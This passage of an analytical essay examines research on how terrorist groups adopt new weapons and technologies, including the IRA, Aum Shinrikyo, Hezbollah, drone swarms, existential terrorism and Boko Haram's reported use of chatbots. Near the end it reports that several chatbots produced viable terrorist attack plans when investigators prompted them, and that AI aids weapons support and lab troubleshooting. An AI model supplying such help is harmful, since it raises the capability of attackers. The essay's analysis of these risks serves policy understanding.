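Even a reliable correlation between having allies and pursuing CBRN weapons could have several explanations. Allies might supply ideas and skills, groups that already want such weapons might seek allies, or intelligence agencies might watch well-connected groups more closely and so find more of their plots. Aum doesn't fit the pattern. It was hostile to every other sect in Japan and had little contact with the outside world, yet it went further with these weapons than any other group. Connections might well make groups more likely to pursue CBRN weapons in general but still be of little help in identifying a group like Aum.

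### Why the IRA did not take up suicide bombing

Suicide bombing has spread much more widely than CBRN weapons, so researchers have more cases to study. Horowitz argues that adopting it takes little money but a lot of organisational change. A group has to recruit different people and train them differently, since a bomber who will die doesn't need to learn how to escape or withstand interrogation. Horowitz expects experienced groups to be good at improving what they already do and bad at changes that upset their habits.

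His evidence includes the Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, formidable organisations that were all well established before suicide attacks became common in the 1980s. None of them adopted the tactic in the short or medium term. Among religiously motivated groups, very young ones were likely to adopt it, and the probability fell sharply with age.

Horowitz's argument can explain why the IRA was inventive with mortars but didn't adopt suicide bombing. A better mortar left the organisation much as it was. Similarly, FARC built submarines but reportedly tried to adopt suicide bombing and failed. It therefore makes little sense to call a group innovative or conservative in general, and Ackerman's five traits would be more useful if they accounted for how much a particular innovation disrupts the group.

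Ackerman and Horowitz agree about tacit knowledge. In the 1990s Osama bin Laden had money, weapons and committed followers, but he sent operatives to learn about suicide attacks from Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia group, despite deep theological differences. Al-Qaeda then used what the operatives learned to bomb two American embassies in East Africa in 1998. Aum had no comparable teacher to help it with biological weapons.

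Horowitz and Ackerman disagree more about what groups want. Horowitz assumes that every terrorist group has an incentive to adopt a tactic that lets it do more harm, so he concentrates on whether the group is able to. Ackerman doesn't take the desire for granted. The IRA forced people to drive car bombs by threatening their families, which Horowitz doesn't count as adoption because the drivers weren't members. It is hard to tell from this case who is right, because the IRA may have been unable to reorganise itself to produce willing bombers, or its leaders and supporters may not have wanted any.

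### Fascination or necessity

Before the 2010 workshop, Dolnik had already compared Aum with three other groups in his doctoral thesis at Nanyang Technological University, *Tactical and Technological Innovation in Terrorist Campaigns* (2006): the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine – General Command (PFLP-GC), a Chechen battalion called Riyadus-Salikhin, and the Greek group November 17. He tested ten possible drivers of innovation in each case and looked for those that matched how innovative the group had been.

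Ackerman found that the strongest sign a group would innovate radically was a non-rational attachment to a weapon, a technology or innovation itself. Without that attachment, a group under pressure from new defences or rivals would probably change its methods a little, choose different targets or attack more intensely rather than innovate radically.

Like Ackerman, Dolnik thinks that terrorists mostly improve on existing methods and that a leader's enthusiasms matter. But in Ackerman's comparison, pressure that existing technology can't relieve is a leading reason to attempt difficult engineering, and the IRA is his best example. Dolnik would expect the same pressure to produce only modest changes. Part of the disagreement may come from definitions, since sixteen versions of a mortar could be one radical innovation followed by many small ones. The disagreement still affects whether analysts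 should pay most attention to what a group's leaders admire, as Dolnik's view implies, or look first at what has stopped working for the group, as Ackerman's does.

Four groups are too few to settle the matter, since several combinations of the ten possible drivers will fit all four equally well. Dolnik's 2010 paper on Aum doesn't add an independent test, because it examines the same cult with much the same list of drivers.

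DeVore, Stähli and Franke, in *Dynamics of Insurgent Innovation*, object to the choice of groups. They argue that two of the three groups Dolnik treats as innovative, Aum and the PFLP-GC, pursued sophisticated technology without a coherent strategy and achieved little. They overstate the case against Aum by calling Tokyo its "sole attack", since Aum also killed people in Matsumoto. Their broader criticism is still sound, because a study of groups strongly attracted to exotic weapons will tend to find that this attraction matters.

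DeVore and colleagues chose to study Hezbollah, which had remained effective through three decades of conflict with Israel. Its strong performance in the 2006 war came largely from methods it had used since its early years, such as tunnels, rockets and anti-tank ambushes. Field commanders made many of the improvements through trial and error, and a central council spread the good ones through the organisation. They also cite research showing that bomb-makers in the IRA similarly drove many of its improvements. In both groups, people who used the weapons could change them, while Asahara's scientists had much less freedom to do so.

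This suggests that Ackerman's 2010 paper may give too much weight to the moment a leader decides to adopt something, and too little to what happens in the lower ranks over the following years. But DeVore and colleagues picked Hezbollah because it was successful. To say how much its steady improvements helped, they would also need to look at groups that improved steadily and lost.

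## What does he expect of drones, biotechnology and AI?

Ackerman warned about the difficulty of prediction in an article titled "It is Hard to Predict the Future" (2006) and a paper on the perils of predicting WMD terrorism (2008). US agencies have still paid him for forecasting work. In his curriculum vitae, Ackerman (2023) lists a project worth about $1 million, finished in 2020, to build a repeatable process for discovering technologies that might affect efforts against WMD. In 2019 he also wrote a report for the National Intelligence Council on what officials needed to know about terrorist innovation over the next decade.

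### A spreadsheet that looks ten years ahead

Ackerman's most direct attempt to turn ideas about adoption into forecasts is a project for the Department of Homeland Security. The University of Nebraska at Omaha's *Anticipating Terrorist Technology Adoption to Secure the Homeland* describes the plan. The researchers first search systematically for early signs of technologies or trends that may matter later, a method called horizon scanning. They then develop a model that estimates how likely a particular group is to adopt a given technology successfully. Analysts would use the model through an Excel tool that forecasts up to ten years ahead, and they could add new groups or change the entries for existing ones. The technologies that prompted the project include 3D printing, biological weapons and AI.

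Ackerman's 2010 list of preconditions, drivers and barriers gives no weights, so the tool needs more than the list to produce a likelihood. The team has to decide how much the lack of a specialist should lower a group's score, and whether a rich sponsor can make up for it. Neither public description of the project explains how the team makes these decisions.

Ackerman gives the budget as $311,857 and the aim as a "validated" tool, but neither description includes a forecast or a track record. Since 2019 he has also worked on a separate project, with about $936,000 over four years, to find a cheap way of validating models of how adversaries adapt. Those models cover tactical and operational behaviour, where an analyst may not have to wait ten years to check a prediction.

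The tool would be hard to test even with plenty of results, because most groups never adopt most technologies. Suppose, as an invented example, that an analyst scores 50 groups on 10 technologies and 15 of the 500 pairs end in adoption. A forecaster who always answers "no" is right 97 per cent of the time but misses every adoption. A tool that flags 30 pairs, 10 of them correctly, raises 20 false alarms and misses 5 adoptions. It is right only 95 per cent of the time, but analysts would still prefer it. A fair test would therefore have to report missed adoptions and false alarms separately.

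The experts at the 2010 workshop, including Ackerman, were pessimistic about finding any predictive indicators. According to *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect*, they thought intelligence or police work could have provided a warning in five of their seven cases, but that the warning's significance was clear only in hindsight. Groups learn gradually and can combine older innovations in almost endless ways. The attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, combined hijacking with suicide bombing. Neither was new, so a scan for emerging technologies would probably have missed the combination.

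The workshop did accept two indicators: specific threats by a group's leaders and earlier attempts to use innovative tactics. It warned officials not to dismiss failed attempts, because a group can learn from them. But these indicators appear only after a group has begun to act, and they are unlikely to give ten years' notice.

The experts also concluded that indicators must be specific to each innovation. Ackerman's later project partly meets this requirement, since it scores one group against one technology at a time. Its question is also easier to answer, because an analyst may be able to say that a group will probably adopt drones within a decade without knowing where it will use them.

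### Several drones at once

A research institute in Vienna published Ackerman's essay "The Emerging Terrorist Technological Landscape" in 2021. A longer paper, *A Plague of Locusts?* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek 2023, first published online in 2022), considers how terrorists might use several drones in one attack, either by having them simply arrive together or by having them coordinate with one another.

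Because there was little direct evidence, the three researchers drew on work about terrorist innovation, suicide bombing, airpower and CBRN terrorism. They then assessed the threat as a combination of motivations and capabilities.

In *Swarming Terror*, a shorter article for policymakers, Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek (2022) judged that terrorists could quite easily acquire numerous drones but would still face considerable challenges. They thought the most severe attacks of this kind could cause mass casualties. The challenges fit Ackerman's point that adopters need "software" as well as "hardware", since a group can buy twenty drones much faster than it can learn to fly them together.

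Events since then have weakened the obstacles on both sides. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* says Islamic State's drones in Iraq caused alarm and delayed operations but did little serious damage. In June 2025, by contrast, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb severely damaged or destroyed dozens of Russian aircraft with drones that relied on commercial hardware and software. The article concludes that any actor can now carry out precision strikes from a significant range. That is probably too strong, because Ukraine is a state with an army and intelligence services, and its success doesn't show that a small group in hiding could organise the same operation.

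Coordinating several drones may be getting easier too. Past terrorist attacks generally used a single drone, according to The Strategist's *Terrorists are adapting to new drone technology. Australia must follow*, because secret networks divide their members into separate cells, which makes it hard to coordinate several pilots. Autonomous drones would remove much of that difficulty. A group could then buy some of the "software", in this case coordination, along with the hardware, a possibility that Ackerman's 2010 framework hardly allows for.

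In 2023 Ackerman was also working with colleagues at Texas Tech University on a model of how likely terrorists are to launch a successful drone attack in the United States. It uses the Monte Carlo method, which repeats a calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs to give a range of results. The accuracy of those results depends on the inputs, and an estimate of how hard it is to coordinate several drones, for example, would need revising as drones become more autonomous.

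### Could terrorists destroy humanity?

In their article *Existential Terrorism* (2023), the security researcher Zachary Kallenborn and Ackerman ask whether terrorists could cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. They conclude that it is theoretically possible but extremely unlikely in the near to medium term.

They first consider motive. Among eight billion people, they reason, a few will almost certainly want to end the world. But an individual would find this much harder than a group would, and a group needs members who share the wish. Only a few ideologies could inspire that shared wish, such as the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can begin, or that humanity must disappear so that other species can flourish. Even these beliefs can limit the choice of weapon. The radical environmental group RISE wanted a few enlightened people to repopulate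 the Earth, so it would not have wanted a method that left the planet uninhabitable.

Terrorists would need enormous leverage to cause human extinction through a direct attack. Of the weapons that already exist, Kallenborn and Ackerman think only biological ones could plausibly provide it on their own, because organisms reproduce and contagious ones spread. They have little doubt that biological weapons could cause mass casualties, but they think extinction would be much harder to cause because disease has natural limits and people can respond. Their main worry about modern biotechnology is "deskilling", meaning that better tools reduce the education and experience a task requires. They report that experts disagree about how far this has gone. Some point to persistent technical obstacles, while others expect most of these to be overcome in time.

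The article also covers machines that nobody has built, including an artificial superintelligence, an AI that would outperform people at every cognitive task. In 2023 the authors put the immediate risk of terrorists using one at zero because none existed. They expected the risk to rise as soon as somebody built one. The size of the increase would depend partly on whether a user needed a huge data centre or only a laptop, and on how much tacit knowledge was required.

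Terrorists might also try to threaten humanity by provoking states into a nuclear war, since they could not plausibly obtain enough nuclear weapons of their own. They could not count on this working, because it would depend on political and military leaders reacting in particular ways during a crisis.

A "spoiler" attack instead sabotages efforts to prevent a catastrophe. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth, a terrorist who sabotaged the mission to deflect it might injure nobody directly and still contribute to human extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman think such sabotage may require only modest skill, but it matters only if the danger is already close and nobody can repeat the mission in time. If terrorists disrupted a climate summit, for example, governments could hold another. Removing the safeguards on a dangerous AI would also count as a spoiler, though that would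 take more technical understanding.

Terrorists could also raise the risk unintentionally. A government might respond to a biological attack by restricting research so severely that scientists would be unprepared for a later natural pandemic. Or a state might deploy a powerful AI without safeguards in its rush to hunt down a terrorist group. The authors call this "systemic harm".

Across these routes, the authors suggest that the less skill an attack needs, the more it tends to depend on favourable circumstances. This is a sensible way to organise the problem, but their ratings of each route are preliminary judgements. There is no past case to check them against, because Aum Shinrikyo and others who had the ambition all fell far short.

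Ackerman explained the article in a September 2023 interview, *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI* (Stone, 2023). He called AI a potential "force multiplier" and gave the example of terrorists hacking an AI that controlled nuclear weapons. He thought creating a malevolent AI would be extremely difficult and considered the idea highly speculative. One that could destroy humanity on its own might arrive in five years, in fifty, or never. He thought biotechnology was the only technology at the time that terrorists could feasibly produce and deploy themselves to threaten human existence, and even that would take very advanced knowledge and special equipment.

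He told Stone that the threat of extinction was "not something that I would lose sleep over at the moment". Readers can infer little from this about his views on smaller biological attacks or ordinary terrorists using chatbots. He described the article as largely a thought experiment, more speculative than his usual research.

### From his framework to AI

Ackerman doesn't appear to have set out a general view of AI and terrorism since that interview. In 2025 he, Behlendorf and others published a framework for generating benchmarks to evaluate AI models for biological threats, but it doesn't forecast what terrorists will do with those models. The University at Albany also lists a radiological and nuclear horizon scan that he led until February 2025. His 2023 remarks came before today's models, so they can't be taken as his opinion of them. What follows is inference from applying his framework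 for terrorists' adoption of technology to AI.

A terrorist group's decision to adopt a chatbot is separate from a decision to use it to help adopt a weapon. By the attributes Ackerman takes from Rogers, the chatbot should spread quickly because it costs little to try, is easy to use, produces results a member can see at once, and requires hardly any reorganisation. A biological weapon has almost none of these advantages. AI may give a group easier access to written knowledge about such a weapon, but the group still has to want the weapon, pay for the work and find people with the practical skill to do it.

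The best evidence on chatbots as a tool comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she found that both of the group's major factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, operational security and reviews after missions. They had adopted it faster and more systematically than earlier analysts had described. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), Juelich writes that former members told her they had begun using AI years ago.

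Several details fit Ackerman's account. Chow's *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (2026) reports that foreign operatives trained Boko Haram members to use the chatbots, so outside connections mattered even for a product that anyone can open in a browser. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter explaining the interest in AI: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." If AI makes failed experiments less damaging, or members merely believe it does, one of the reasons Ackerman gave for terrorists' caution weakens.

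The interviews can't show how much difference AI made, because they record what 27 former members remembered and believed, and there is no similar group without AI for comparison. According to Small Wars Journal, Juelich acknowledges limitations in the research and suggests that for now AI may help only with planning attacks and solving problems. She is also concerned that the group is both enthusiastic about AI and open to mass-casualty weapons.

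Chatbots will supply some of what a plotter asks for. Juelich notes that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when investigators from the US Government Accountability Office prompted them, as the office reported in November 2026. But many attackers fail when they have to carry out a viable plan.

The political scientist Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian take roughly that position in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. They expect AI to reinforce existing trends, such as online propaganda and attacks by individuals, rather than create new forms of terrorism. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, and these methods still work. They think AI will make less skilled attackers modestly more competent, but won't remove stress and inexperience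 or supply the trust and organisation that a complex operation needs. They also expect AI to help the police and intelligence services, though at a risk to privacy.

Broekaert and Clarke, writing about Islamic State, also object to assuming that a new technology must transform terrorism. They grant that extremists built whole recruitment networks on social media, but argue against treating every such gain as a revolution.

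Bergen is more worried about biological weapons. Although he is sceptical about the alarm after 2001, he thinks AI and synthetic biology will likely let terrorists create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not. He takes the warnings seriously partly because they now come from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians. Those leaders know what their models can do, but they have no special knowledge of what happens inside a terrorist group, which Ackerman's work suggests matters just as much.

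CSIS and Bergen differ partly over how much of the necessary skill an AI model can replace. CSIS lists tacit knowledge among the major remaining constraints on biological weapons, but it also cites assessments in which advanced models increasingly outperform highly trained experts at narrow tasks, including troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Troubleshooting is a good part of what an apprentice learns from a master. If a model can do it from a novice's description of what went wrong, then some knowledge that seemed tacit had just never been written down in a convenient form. The novice still has to notice the problem, describe it correctly and have the manual skill to fix it. A model's score on written questions can't show how often novices would manage that, so researchers have to watch them work on harmless laboratory tasks, some with a model and some without.

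AI might have eased some of Aum Shinrikyo's limits but not others. A model might have made up for some of its scientists' lack of practical experience, and it would have given them technical advice that wasn't influenced by devotion to Asahara. But the scientists would still have had to tell him the bad news.

AI could matter more by reducing the number of people a project needs. The CSIS authors expect it to help smaller actors do things that once required larger organisations. They see the greater danger in cults and in nihilistic individuals who, unlike most terrorist groups, have no supporters to lose. Kallenborn and Ackerman found it somewhat reassuring that a world-ending plot would probably need several people with the same goal. Someone working with a capable model might need fewer colleagues, which would leave fewer people who could refuse to help or go to the police.
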